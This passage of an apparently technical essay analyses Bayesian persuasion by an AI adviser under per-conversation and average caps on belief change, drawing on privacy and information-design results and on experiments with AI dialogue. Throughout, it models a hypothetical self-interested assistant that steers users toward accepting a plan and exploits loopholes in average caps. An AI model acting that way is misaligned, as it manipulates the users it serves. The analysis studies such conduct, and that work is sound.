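The assistant needed only two posteriors under every cap in the table. Babichenko and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of ex post constraints, some optimal policy uses no more distinct posteriors than there are states of the world, provided at least one policy satisfies the constraints. The same bound holds in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, which has no such constraints.

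Two states are enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose the cap is 20 points and the assistant leaves 30% of users at a belief of 10%, 40% at 30% and 30% at 50%. The three shares must add up to 1 and the beliefs must average to the prior, so the only way to vary the shares is to move users from the middle belief to the outer two in equal numbers, or back again. The assistant's payoff changes at a constant rate as users move, so it can move them in whichever direction does not lower its payoff until one share reaches zero. Here the middle group disappears and acceptance rises from 30% to 50%. The two remaining beliefs were already within the cap, so the policy still complies.

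With k states there are k equations, and the same argument leaves at most k posteriors. Most of the formal proof deals with the assistant being able to choose from infinitely many posteriors. Babichenko and colleagues first show that an extreme point of the set of permitted policies, meaning a policy that is not a mixture of two others, achieves the best payoff. They then show that such a policy uses at most 2^k posteriors, and finally reduce that bound to k.

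If the allowed beliefs form a convex set, the result follows directly from the concave-envelope method. The longer proof also covers sets with a gap, which can have quite different effects. Suppose a rule forbids the assistant to leave any user with a belief between 40% and 60% that the plan suits them, so that no recommendation is close to a coin toss. The assistant's best posteriors are now 0% and 60%. It recommends the plan to 500 of 1,000 users, the plan suits 300 of those 500, and 800 users decide correctly instead of 700. This rule is also an ex post constraint, but it improves decisions by requiring larger shifts in belief, whereas no cap on the shift made the self-interested assistant's users more accurate.

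### Fences in the user's own mind

Vølund's earlier model of persuasion on compact subsets confines the receiver's posteriors to a closed set of beliefs. Babichenko and colleagues describe it as equivalent to ex post constraints, and their result on the number of posteriors tightens a bound of Vølund's. But Vølund, drawing on cognitive science, suggested the model to describe how people react to unwelcome messages, so the limit comes from the receiver rather than from a rule.

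*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) includes the example of a *conservative* updater, whose final belief is a weighted average of her prior and the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes. With equal weights in the adviser example, even proof that the plan suits her would raise her belief only from 30% to 65%, and proof that it does not would lower it only to 15%. The assistant's best policy leaves her at 15% or 50%, and she accepts 43% of the time. A 20-point cap would not protect her any further, because both beliefs are within 20 points of her prior. If she gave her prior a weight of more than 5/7, no single conversation could persuade her, though several might.

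### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy*, a standard for releasing statistics without exposing the people they describe, sets a limit much like the per-conversation one. Its users include the US Census Bureau, Google and Apple. *Information Design for Differential Privacy* (Schmutte and Yoder, 2026) gives the example of a school district that wants to know how many young children live in 100 households. A statistical agency publishes the number with random noise added. The noise must be large enough that changing any one household's record would multiply the probability of any published figure by no more than e^ε and no less than 1/e^ε. The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more privacy.

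This is a condition on messages, but Bayes' rule turns it into a condition on beliefs. For any two versions of the database, A and B,

(posterior odds of A against B) ÷ (prior odds of A against B) = P(figure if A) ÷ P(figure if B).

If A and B differ in one record, the right-hand side lies between 1/e^ε and e^ε, so the left-hand side must too. Schmutte and Yoder can therefore describe differential privacy as a limit on the reader's posteriors and use the concave-envelope method to find the best way to publish. In the school example, with ε = 1, the standard method of adding noise gives the district an expected squared error of 5.09, and the best method under the same limit gives 3.78.

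In the adviser example, the same rule would cap the change in log-odds at ε. A recommendation first becomes effective when ε reaches ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The assistant then recommends the plan to 70% of the users it suits and 30% of the others, and 42% of all users accept. At ε = ln 9, or about 2.2, acceptance rises to 56%. Looser caps bring acceptance closer to 60%, but it stays below that level because a log-odds cap rules out certainty.

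Differential privacy holds whatever the reader believed beforehand, and a cap on changes in log-odds shares this advantage. A developer using such a cap would not need to know each user's starting belief, but it would with a cap in percentage points.

The commitment requirement also applies here. Schmutte and Yoder note that a publisher who had already seen the database could choose a method that prints exactly those data whatever the database contains. The output would never vary, so the method would meet the standard with ε = 0 while revealing everything. Similarly, an assistant could look up whether the plan suits a user and then adopt either "always recommend" or "never recommend". Neither policy alone conveys any evidence, but a user who knew how the assistant chose between them would learn the truth. A limit on the messaging policy therefore has to cover every step from the facts to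 the message, including the choice of policy.

Differential privacy has a different purpose, however. Like the privacy limits on advertising platforms, it protects the people whom the messages describe, not the reader. The school district can learn a good deal about the total while learning little about any one household. The adviser example has only one claim, and the user needs to know about it. Babichenko and colleagues similarly reject differential privacy for advertising auctions, because the hidden fact is about one individual and a personalised advertisement has to depend on it. Personal advice also has to depend on facts about the individual.

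Differential privacy also limits the effect of one record at a time. This limits beliefs about one person only if the reader regards people's records as independent. Suppose an illness always affects all four members of a household or none of them, and each person has a record. If changing one record can change the odds by a factor of 2, changing all four can change them by a factor of up to 16, and the reader's odds that any one member is ill can change by as much. A cap placed directly on how far belief in a claim may change avoids this problem.

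### Ex-post privacy

Xu and Zhao's *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) studies a wider family of rules, which they call ex-post privacy. They divide what a message might reveal into a sensitive part, such as a consumer's race and gender, and the rest, such as her willingness to pay. Each rule requires every posterior belief about the sensitive part to lie in a fixed set. Differential privacy is one such rule.

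Xu and Zhao require this set to be convex because, they argue, if a policy is permissible, any less informative policy should be too. This reason also matters for beliefs. Merging two messages into one produces a belief between the original two, so every belief between two permitted ones must also be permitted. The rule against beliefs from 40% to 60% fails this test because it lets the assistant tell every user the truth but forbids some vaguer answers.

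They prove that if the set of permitted beliefs is convex, the most informative permitted policies lead users only to beliefs at its extreme points, or corners. For a single claim, these are the two ends of the allowed range. *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (2025), an earlier paper by the same pair, adds that every other permitted policy is a noisier version of one of these policies. Suppose a user thinks three phone plans are equally likely to be the cheapest, and a rule lets the odds between any two of them change by a factor of at most 2. The strongest permitted messages either favour one plan, which gives beliefs of 50%, 25% and 25%, or count against one, which gives 40%, 40% and 20%.

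The adviser does not always change users' beliefs as much as the limit allows. With a 25-point cap, it could raise their belief to 55%, but it stops at 50% because that is enough for them to accept. The results of Xu and Zhao therefore describe the most an assistant is allowed to reveal under a limit, and a self-interested assistant may reveal less.

The division into sensitive and other matters could be useful for AI assistants. A developer might limit how far conversations move beliefs about which party would govern better, but set no limit for beliefs about polling stations. Xu and Zhao build their most informative policies by first releasing what the rule permits about the sensitive part, then adding whatever leaves the belief about that part unchanged. This would work well for polling stations but badly for the effect of a tax on rents, since a user who learns about that effect may well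 change her mind about the party that proposed the tax.

### Rare large shifts and common small ones

A per-conversation limit is attractive mainly because it allows no exceptions. Writing about privacy, Babichenko and colleagues argue that an ex post limit on KL divergence gives each individual relatively robust protection, because it rules out a very revealing message even if that message is unlikely to be sent.

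Strict differential privacy can make statistics much less accurate, so many data publishers use a relaxed version with a second parameter, δ, which lets the bound fail with a small probability. In *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) calculated how far statistics released this way can change someone's belief that a given person is in the dataset. In their simulations with normally distributed noise, the bounds failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory allows.

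That result probably offers little reassurance about an assistant. The failures in a data release come from random noise, but an assistant that gains from persuasion would use its exceptions on purpose. Suppose a 10-point cap did not apply to 1% of conversations. The assistant could raise the belief of 1% of users from 30% to 50%, while everyone else's fell only to 29.8%. With a million users, 10,000 would accept, whereas the strict cap would allow no acceptances.

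Sørensen and colleagues also note that a privacy budget has no intuitive meaning as a level of risk. If it were used to cap belief change, ε = 1 would let a user's confidence in a claim rise from 50% to 73%, from 30% to 54% or from 1% to 2.7%. A cap in percentage points is easier to understand.

Even a strict per-conversation limit permits a small push in every conversation, and users who trust the assistant too much can all move the same way. Suppose a million such users have beliefs in a claim spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and act on it at 50% or more. If the assistant raises each belief by 10 points, capped at 100%, it complies with a 10-point limit, and the 100,000 users who started between 40% and 50% change their decision. If it instead moved only 100 people, from 20% to 80%, it would break the limit 100 times but change only 100 decisions.

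## A limit on the average

By contrast, a 1-point limit on the average forbids the push to all million users, which moves beliefs by about 9.5 points on average, since users who start above 90% have less room to rise. It allows the 100 large pushes, which average 0.006 points per user.

In the notation that Babichenko and colleagues use for both limits, a messaging policy complies with an average limit if

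average of f(posterior) ≤ c,

where each posterior counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2021), in *Bayesian Privacy*, use the same pair of limits for what an institution learns about the people who deal with it. One version caps the KL divergence between its prior and posterior for every type of person, and the other caps the expected divergence over all types.

We can rewrite any per-conversation limit as an average limit on a different function, the larger of f and c. This function never falls below c, so its average stays within c only if it equals c in every conversation, which means that f never exceeds c. The four users from the start had beliefs that moved by 1, 2, 3 and 30 points. Under a 10-point limit, the new function has values of 10, 10, 10 and 30 for them. The average is 15, which breaks the limit, because the three small shifts no longer offset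 Dev's large one. Anything proved about average limits in general therefore holds for per-conversation limits too.

An average limit is weaker than a per-conversation limit with the same f and c, and how much weaker depends on the sender's payoff. Babichenko and colleagues prove a general bound on the difference, but it does not cover payoffs that are zero below a threshold, such as the adviser's.

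### The adviser example with an average cap

Suppose the average absolute shift may not exceed 10 percentage points. Across 1,000 users, the shifts can then total at most 10,000 points. Raising one user from 30% to 50% uses 20 points, and because the shifts of Bayesian users must balance, other users' beliefs must fall by a total of 20 points. Each acceptance therefore uses 40 points, so the assistant can obtain at most 250 acceptances.

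The 250 rises use 5,000 points. The assistant can use the other 5,000 to lower 167 users from 30% to 0%, leaving the other 583 users' beliefs unchanged. With a cap of c, the share of users who accept is c/0.4, or 2.5c. This holds up to a cap of 24 points, the average shift under the assistant's best policy without a limit.

| Cap | Accept, out of 1,000 | Wrongly accept | Wrongly reject | Accept if the cap applies to every conversation |
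| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 points | 100 | 50 | 250 | 0 |
| 10 points | 250 | 125 | 175 | 0 |
| 20 points | 500 | 250 | 50 | 500 |
| 24 points | 600 | 300 | 0 | 545 |

As with the per-conversation cap, 300 users decide wrongly in every row. But acceptance now rises steadily with the cap instead of jumping at 20 points, and 25 users in 1,000 accept even under a 1-point cap. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) calls a constrained problem *value-eliminating* if, at some prior, the constraint removes the sender's whole gain from persuasion. A 10-point per-conversation cap does this to the adviser at a prior of 30%, but an average cap above zero doesn't do it at any prior.

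At exactly 20 points, the two limits allow the same number of acceptances. The best policy under the per-conversation cap moves every user by 20 points, so it also reaches the limit on the average.

The assistant can carry out the policy for a 10-point average simply by picking 417 of the 1,000 users at random, treating them exactly as it would without a limit, and telling the others nothing. It recommends the plan to 250 of the 417 and tells the remaining 167 that the plan is not for them. The limit fully protects the other 583 users but does not protect the 417 at all. An auditor would find an average shift of 10 points, although no user's belief moved by 10 points.

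Other policies do equally well. The assistant could recommend the plan to 250 users and send the remaining 750 a single message that lowers their belief to about 23%. Acceptance and the average shift are the same as before, but no user learns for certain that the plan is wrong for her.

### The price of influence

Economists often analyse a limit by replacing it with a price. Say an acceptance is worth 1 to the assistant, and it must pay t for each unit of average movement, where one unit is 100 points. It then maximises

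share who accept − t × average absolute shift.

Doval and Skreta (2018) prove in *Constrained Information Design* that this approach gives the right answer for average limits under standard technical conditions. For each penalty rate, the total is the sender's highest payoff after the penalty plus t × c, the penalty for using the full allowance. The lowest total across all rates equals the sender's best payoff under the cap. The rate that gives this lowest total is the *Lagrange multiplier*, which measures how much the sender would gain from a slightly looser cap.

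In the adviser example, the best policy without a limit gives 0.6 − 0.24t after subtracting t times its average movement, and silence gives 0. The total is the larger of these plus tc. If c is below 0.24, the total is smallest at t = 2.5, so the assistant's payoff is 2.5c, as before. Each point of movement for one user is therefore worth 0.025 acceptances, or one per 40 points.

A regulator could not get the same result by charging this price instead of setting a cap. At a price of 2.5, the assistant earns nothing from any of these policies, so it has no reason to prefer 250 acceptances to none or to 600. At a slightly lower price it would persuade 600 users, and at a slightly higher price it would persuade nobody. Doval and Skreta warn that the same difficulty arises in calculations, where several policies can tie at the correct price and some of them break the limit or fall short of the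 best payoff under it.

The multiplier on the limit also depends on the user's prior, as *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* notes of Doval and Skreta's multipliers. A user who starts at 40% needs a rise of 10 points, so her acceptance uses 20 points of the limit and the multiplier is 5. For a user who starts at 20%, acceptance uses 60 points and the multiplier is about 1.7.

This matters when one average covers different kinds of users. Suppose 500 users start at 40% and 500 at 20%, the assistant knows which is which, and the average shift over all 1,000 may not exceed 5 points. The assistant gets the most acceptances, 250, by using all 5,000 points of permitted shift on the first group and telling the second group nothing. If the 5-point cap applied to each group separately, it could get 125 acceptances in the first group and about 42 in the second, for a total of about 167. So the same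 cap can permit more persuasion when the average covers a more varied population.

Le Treust and Tomala extend their model to a mixture of persuasion problems and find the same kind of pooling, because their limit applies to the total information across all the problems. How much the sender gains from each acceptance also matters. In the example, the assistant would have no reason to use points on the 20% group unless an acceptance there were worth three times as much as one in the 40% group.

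Cheng and You also predict from the theory that persuasion works best on people with intermediate beliefs, because a fairly small shift can change what they do. An average cap gives a self-interested assistant a reason to look for such users. Experiments on people show that persuasion has uneven effects even without a cap, so the cap is not the only cause.

### Why an average limit can require more messages

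For a single claim, two messages are always enough under a per-conversation limit. Under an average limit the sender may need three, as in an example from Le Treust and Tomala. A firm has two projects, one good and one bad, and investors think each is equally likely to be the good one. They fund a project only if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good, and the firm gains if they fund either. Without a limit, the firm would reveal which project is good. In the example, its messages may convey only 0.19 bits of information on average, while full disclosure would take 1 bit.

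With two messages, the firm does best by promoting one project, which wins funding about 30% of the time. With three, it recommends the first project in about 21% of cases and the second in another 21%, and otherwise sends a message that leaves investors' belief at 50%. Because this third message uses none of the allowance, the firm wins funding more often, 41% of the time.

Doval and Skreta prove that with k states and m average constraints, some optimal policy uses at most k + m distinct posteriors, provided an optimal policy exists. The reason extends the counting argument for per-conversation limits, in which the sender moved users between three posteriors until one group was empty. Under an average limit, that move also changes the average shift, so the sender may have to stop with all three groups still in use. With a fourth posterior, the sender could again empty one group without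 breaking the limit or lowering the payoff.

The result also has a geometric form. Suppose each posterior has a second coordinate, which records how much of the allowance it uses. The payoff graph then lies over a plane instead of a line, and its concave envelope is a surface. The sender's best payoff is the height of this surface above the point given by the prior and the cap. It takes three points to determine a flat piece of surface, compared with two for a straight segment, so the sender may need a third posterior. Each further constraint adds a dimension and may require one more posterior.

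Babichenko and colleagues show that no smaller bound holds in general. In their construction, all k states are equally likely. The sender earns 1 at each of m chosen beliefs, 1/2 when the receiver is certain of the state, and 0 otherwise. The m constraints cap the probability of each chosen belief at 1/(2m). The only optimal policy induces each chosen belief with exactly that probability and divides the remaining 1/2 equally among the k beliefs in which the receiver is certain of the state. This policy therefore has k + m posteriors.

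Many problems need fewer posteriors. Doval and Skreta show that a constraint that does not bind adds none, and that in many settings the sender never needs more posteriors than the receiver has actions. The adviser example is one of these settings, because the user can only accept or reject. The users at 0% and the users at 30% all reject, so the assistant can send them all the same message instead, which leaves them at 23%. Merging messages in this way never increases the average shift, whether it is measured in absolute terms or in KL divergence.

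An average limit can also apply to something other than shifts in belief. In another of Doval and Skreta's examples, the judge has time either to hear the prosecutor or to consult a source of his own, so the prosecutor must offer information that is at least as useful. Similarly, if an assistant competes with a search engine that would let users decide correctly 80% of the time, the assistant has to match that figure. Its best policy is then the same as under the rule against beliefs from 40% to 60%, and half of the users accept. Each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers acceptance by one point.

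### Limits on information

When f is KL divergence from the prior, the average limit caps the mutual information between the truth and the assistant's messages. The assistant is then no longer indifferent between the two ways of getting 250 acceptances. The policy that makes 167 users certain averages 0.081 nats per user, because a fall to 0% produces a large KL divergence, while the policy that leaves 750 users at 23% averages 0.030 nats. A self-interested assistant under this limit would therefore avoid telling any user for certain that the plan is not for her, unless the cap was too loose to affect its choice.

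| Average cap in nats | Belief without a recommendation | Users who accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.010 | 28% | 10% |
| 0.030 | 23% | 25% |
| 0.063 | 17% | 40% |
| 0.102 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.195 | 0% | 60% |

Under a limit on the average, each extra unit of information gains the assistant less acceptance as the cap loosens. The first 10 points of acceptance take 0.010 nats, and the last 10 take 0.093. A cap that halves the information the assistant would choose to send therefore loses it only about a sixth of its acceptances.

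A communication channel's *capacity* is the most mutual information that one use of it can carry. Le Treust and Tomala prove that a sender who communicates through a channel can never get a higher payoff than one who faces an average information limit equal to the capacity available per problem. With enough independent copies of the problem, the sender can get as close as it likes to the payoff under that limit by coding its messages across all of them.

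The paper's main example shows how much the second part depends on having many copies. Investors think a firm's project has a 50% chance of being good, and they fund it only if they come to believe the chance is at least 7/8 (87.5%). With unrestricted communication, the firm can get 4/7 (57%) of its projects funded. Suppose instead that it can send only one of two messages about a project, and noise turns each into the other a quarter of the time. Even an honest "good" can then raise the investors' belief only to 75%, so they fund nothing. If the firm has very many projects and equally many noisy messages, it can get about 30% of them funded.

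For a single project, the noise limits what each conversation can do. Whatever the firm does, a message can change the odds by a factor of at most 3, which caps the change in log-odds. The average limit fully describes the channel only when the firm can pool many projects.

Pooling can help even without noise. Suppose the firm may send one two-valued message for every two projects. If it ignores half the projects and uses the best strategy for the rest, it gets 2/7 of all projects funded, or 29%. It can instead send "good" whenever both projects in a pair are good, and one time in six when only one is. The investors then hear "good" a third of the time, and they fund both projects when they do, because each is good with probability 7/8. This raises the funded share to 33%, and with larger groups of projects it can approach 52%. An assistant could use this method with one user who asks about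 many products.

Limits on message length are a rough practical counterpart to limits on belief change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for positions on British policy. In one condition, they slowed the AI to the speed of elite human debaters and held its messages to about the same average length as the debaters', 55 words instead of 294, though individual messages could be longer. The AI's effect on participants' agreement fell by 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10.

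The theory does not fully explain this drop. Revealing whether a single claim is true takes at most one bit, which 55 words can easily carry. A political opinion may rest on many facts, however, and the restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, so participants may have had less to learn from. But across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and a cap on mutual information does not restrict invented facts.

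### Computing the best policy

The adviser example can be solved by hand. For harder cases, Babichenko and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy. In the basic model, it is usually enough to consider one message for each action and solve for how often to send it. This shortcut does not always work with a limit on the average, because the limit depends on the user's exact belief, which the recommended action does not determine.

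The algorithm instead starts from a fixed grid of possible posteriors. For the adviser example the grid could be 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The unknowns are the 101 shares of users who end at each belief. The assistant wants the largest possible share at 50% or above, subject to three conditions:

- The shares add up to 1.
- The beliefs average 30%.
- The average shift is within the cap.

All of these are sums of the unknown shares multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a *linear program*, which computers solve quickly even with many unknowns. The standard solution method also returns a policy with at most k + m posteriors.

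The grid introduces a small error. If the true optimum leaves users at 23⅓%, the program places two thirds of them at 23% and one third at 24%, which keeps the average belief the same. No belief moves by more than a point, so the average shift changes by less than a point, and a finer grid reduces the error. The grid must include the belief at which users change their decision, since a program limited to 49% or 51% would understate acceptance. KL divergence changes very steeply near 0% and 100%, so the algorithm replaces it there with a flatter function that differs only slightly.

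For any chosen error, the algorithm finds a policy whose payoff is within that error of the best and that exceeds each limit by at most the same amount. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the algorithm can avoid exceeding any of them by using slightly tighter limits. This condition always holds for a cap on belief shifts, because an assistant that says nothing doesn't shift anyone's beliefs.

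The running time grows moderately with the number of constraints and the accuracy required, but very fast with the number of states. A grid in steps of one percentage point has 101 beliefs for two states, 5,151 for three and about 4.6 million for five. A better algorithm is unlikely to solve this problem. Babichenko and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method can even approximate the best payoff as the number of states grows, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. An auditor could therefore calculate the most a self-interested assistant could gain under an average cap when a conversation concerns one claim about a phone plan, but probably not when it concerns dozens of connected claims.

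## What each limit costs a self-interested and an honest assistant

With the same measure f and cap c, a self-interested assistant can gain more under an average limit than under a per-conversation limit. How much more depends on what gives it a payoff. At a cap of 20 points, the adviser gains nothing extra from the average limit, but at 10 points it can get acceptances only under the average limit.

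Babichenko and colleagues give an example in which the sender can earn arbitrarily many times more under the average limit than under the per-conversation limit. A claim is true with probability 50%. The sender earns 2q − 1 if the receiver's final belief q is above 50%, and nothing otherwise. The function f is the receiver's belief, and the cap is 1/2 + ε, for a small positive ε.

Under the average limit, the sender can always reveal the truth. Half of the receivers then end at 100% and earn it 1 each, so its average payoff is 1/2. Under the per-conversation limit, no belief may exceed 1/2 + ε, and the sender does best with the beliefs 0 and 1/2 + ε. Beliefs must average to 1/2, so a share of 1/(1 + 2ε) of the receivers end at the higher one, where each earns the sender 2ε:

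payoff = 2ε ÷ (1 + 2ε).

If ε is 0.05, this is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, which is less than a fifth of 1/2. If ε is 0.005, it is about 0.01, which is a fiftieth of 1/2.

However, the average limit has no effect in this example. Because f is the belief itself, its average equals the prior of 50% whatever the sender does, and that is below the cap. The example therefore compares a per-conversation limit with no limit.

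Suppose we keep the prior and the payoff but cap the absolute shift at ε. Rises and falls balance, so the average rise is half the average absolute shift. Each unit of rise adds 2 to the sender's payoff, so the sender can gain at most ε under the average limit. It can also gain ε under the per-conversation limit, by moving half the receivers up by ε and half down by ε, so the gap between the two limits disappears.

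The adviser example limits the absolute shift, but the gap at 10 points remains because the payoff is zero for every belief below 50%.

### A bound on the gap

Babichenko and colleagues also prove that the gap is limited for some payoffs. They require a number M, at least 1, such that for any two beliefs and any weights

weighted average of the two payoffs ≤ M × payoff at the weighted average of the two beliefs.

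Replacing two messages with one vaguer message reduces the sender's payoff by at most a factor of M. If M is 1, the payoff is concave and the sender gains nothing from persuasion.

By the theorem, with m convex limits, the sender's best payoff under the per-conversation version is at least 1/M^m of its best payoff under the average version. If M is 2, using the per-conversation version instead of the average one reduces the sender's best payoff by at most half with one limit and at most three quarters with two. A measure is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Absolute shift and KL divergence are convex, but the size of the change in log-odds is not.

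The proof uses an algorithm that turns any policy satisfying the average limit into one that satisfies the per-conversation limit. The algorithm takes one belief that exceeds the cap and one below it, and pools users who hold them in the proportion that puts their shared belief exactly at the cap. It repeats this until no belief exceeds the cap.

We can follow it with the adviser's policy for a 10-point average limit, which leaves users at 0%, 30% or 50%:

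| Users at a belief of | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 167 | 0 | 583 | 0 | 250 |
| After the first pooling | 167 | 0 | 333 | 500 | 0 |
| After the second pooling | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The 250 users at 50% are 20 points above the prior of 30%. Pooling them with 250 users at 30% puts all 500 at 40%, 10 points from the prior. The 167 users at 0% are 30 points below the prior. Pooling each of them with two users at 30% puts all three at 20%, also 10 points from the prior, and uses the remaining 333 users.

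Each pooling removes at least one belief that is not at the cap, so the process must end. The process cannot run out of users below the cap while others still exceed it, because the average shift would then be above the limit, and pooling never raises the average of a convex measure. No user goes through the process twice for the same limit, so her contribution to the payoff falls by a factor of M only once.

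For the self-interested adviser, though, acceptances drop from 250 to zero. Merging a belief of 50%, where the payoff is 1, with a belief of 30%, where it is zero, gives a belief of 40%, where it is also zero. No finite M can cover a drop from a positive payoff to zero. The same happens whenever the assistant gains only from a completed purchase or a vote and nobody buys or votes over some range of beliefs. Differences between users help only if they eliminate that range. If users' thresholds are spread between 40% and 60%, for instance, the payoff is still zero at every belief below 40%.

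Even when the condition holds, the bound may be a poor guide to how many users the assistant persuades. Suppose the phone company pays the assistant 1 for every conversation and another 1 for every acceptance. The payoff is now 1 or 2, so the condition holds with M = 2. With a 10-point cap, the assistant earns 1.25 per user under the average limit and 1 under the per-conversation limit, well within a factor of 2. Yet it gets 250 acceptances under the average limit and none under the per-conversation limit.

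Babichenko and colleagues designed the theorem for advertising auctions, where the payoff is the highest of several bidders' valuations and M is 2. They show that the bound cannot be improved for any M when there is one limit, and that the gap can reach a factor of m + 1 when there are m limits and M = 2. Whether M^m is the best possible bound for several limits is open. In their examples of large gaps, the measures are again probabilities whose averages never change, so the average limits have no effect. The bound may be looser for limits on the size of belief shifts.

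### An honest assistant in the adviser example

So far the assistant's goal has been for the user to accept. Now suppose its goal is for her to decide correctly. Without a limit, it tells every user the truth, and they all decide correctly.

Under a per-conversation cap of 20 points, the user's belief must stay between 10% and 50%. Throughout that range, rejecting the plan is at least as good for her as accepting it, so no message can help her do better than rejecting it. She is right 70% of the time whatever the assistant does, the same as without it. A lower cap has the same result.

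Under an average cap of 20 points, the assistant can tell some users the truth and say nothing to the rest. Telling everyone the truth would shift beliefs by 42 points on average, so it can inform 20/42 of users, or 476 in 1,000. The plan suits 143 of these users, who accept it but would have rejected it without the conversation. Correct decisions therefore rise from 700 to 843 in 1,000, or about 84%. No policy does better, because fully informing users gives the most correct decisions per point of belief change.

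| Cap | Self-interested, per conversation: users who accept | Self-interested, average: users who accept | Honest, per conversation: correct decisions | Honest, average: correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 0% | 25% | 70% | 77% |
| 20 points | 50% | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| 30 points | 60% | 60% | 80% | 91% |
| 42 points | 60% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| 70 points | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

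An honest assistant needs to move beliefs further than a self-interested one, which stops as soon as the user is willing to accept. The average limit stops affecting the self-interested assistant at 24 points but restricts the honest one until 42. For the per-conversation limit, the figures are 30 and 70. Under either type, a limit loose enough to allow complete honesty therefore doesn't restrict the self-interested assistant, which it was meant to restrain.

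A per-conversation cap can also force an honest assistant to give advice that it knows is wrong. If its recommendations were always right, they would raise a Bayesian user's belief that the plan suits them to 100%. With a 30-point cap, they may raise it only from 30% to 60%, so two in five recommendations must go to users the plan does not suit. The assistant's best policy is to recommend the plan to the 300 users it suits and to 200 others. Vague wording would not avoid the problem, because any message that leaves users at 60% must also go to two users the plan does not suit for every three it does.

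The honest assistant's payoff does satisfy the theorem's condition. The payoff is the user's chance of being right, which is the larger of q and 1 − q, and Babichenko and colleagues prove that the largest of several non-negative linear functions satisfies the condition with M = 2. But the theorem then guarantees only half of 84%, or 42%, which is less than the 70% the user would achieve without any assistant.

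Neither limit improves Bayesian users' decisions. When the assistant is self-interested, these users decide correctly 70% of the time under either limit or with none. When it is honest, a limit can only make their decisions worse. The argument for a limit therefore has to rest on users who trust the assistant too much.

Suppose users believe whatever the assistant tells them, so it can move each belief to any level. Without a limit, a self-interested assistant persuades all 1,000 users to accept, and only 300 decide correctly. With a 10-point cap per conversation, no one accepts, and the number who decide correctly goes back to 700. A 10-point average cap lets the assistant raise the beliefs of 500 users from 30% to 50%, which is enough for them to accept. If it picks them at random, 150 of them are right to accept and 350 of the other 500 are right to reject, so 500 users decide correctly.

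An honest assistant talking to the same users needs to raise the beliefs of only the 300 whom the plan suits, by 20 points each. That averages 6 points per user, which the average cap allows, so all 1,000 users decide correctly. Under the per-conversation cap, 700 users decide correctly. With these numbers, the average cap leads to more correct decisions if the chance that the assistant is honest exceeds 40%, since 1,000 × 0.4 + 500 × 0.6 = 700.

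### What a user can gain from a self-interested AI

The adviser example has only one claim, and users of a self-interested assistant might learn more when a conversation covers several. Yachbes and Tardos bound this gain for an AI that maximises the number of "yes" answers and faces no cap on belief change. If a user would get R₀ of n questions right on average from her prior alone, then with the AI she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right on average, so she still makes at least half as many errors as she would on her own.

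The proof relies on a simple policy that is always available to the AI. In the phone company example, the assistant shows the user her true profile and a second one drawn at random from the prior, without revealing which is hers. If the two differ, each is equally likely to be hers, so she is willing to answer "yes" to every claim that holds in at least one of them. For a claim with a prior of 30%, that happens 51% of the time. Her correct answers and her "yes" answers together cannot exceed n, the number of claims, plus the expected number of true claims, so the "yes" answers the AI can secure this way limit her accuracy.

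The AI's best policy is usually worse for her than this bound suggests. She gains nothing when the claims are independent and little when they are nearly independent. If every combination of facts is at least 90% as likely as it would be under independence, she gets at most one extra correct answer in ten questions on average. In the six-claim example, her expected errors fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Yachbes and Tardos leave open how much larger the gain could be.

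### Correcting false beliefs

A limit on changing beliefs hinders an honest assistant most when a user is confident of something false. Experiments on conspiracy theories give an idea of how large the shift in belief can be. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

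In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic with the AI. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. After the first experiment, 27% of treated participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The average reduction had not faded two months later.

The journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article in 2026. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 and 1,346 participants and still show belief falling by about 20% of its initial level. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's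 *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

In other studies, dialogues with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). They also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*) and in antisemitic ones (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*).

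In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 people, removing possible causes one at a time to find out why the conversations work.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
| --- | --- |
| Standard, with GPT-4 | 10.9 points |
| Instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Instructed to keep replies short | 13.8 points |
| Instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |
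| Standard, with GPT-5.2 | 14.6 points |
| One tailored message from GPT-5.2 | 11.8 points |
| Unrelated topic, with GPT-5.2 | 1.4 points |

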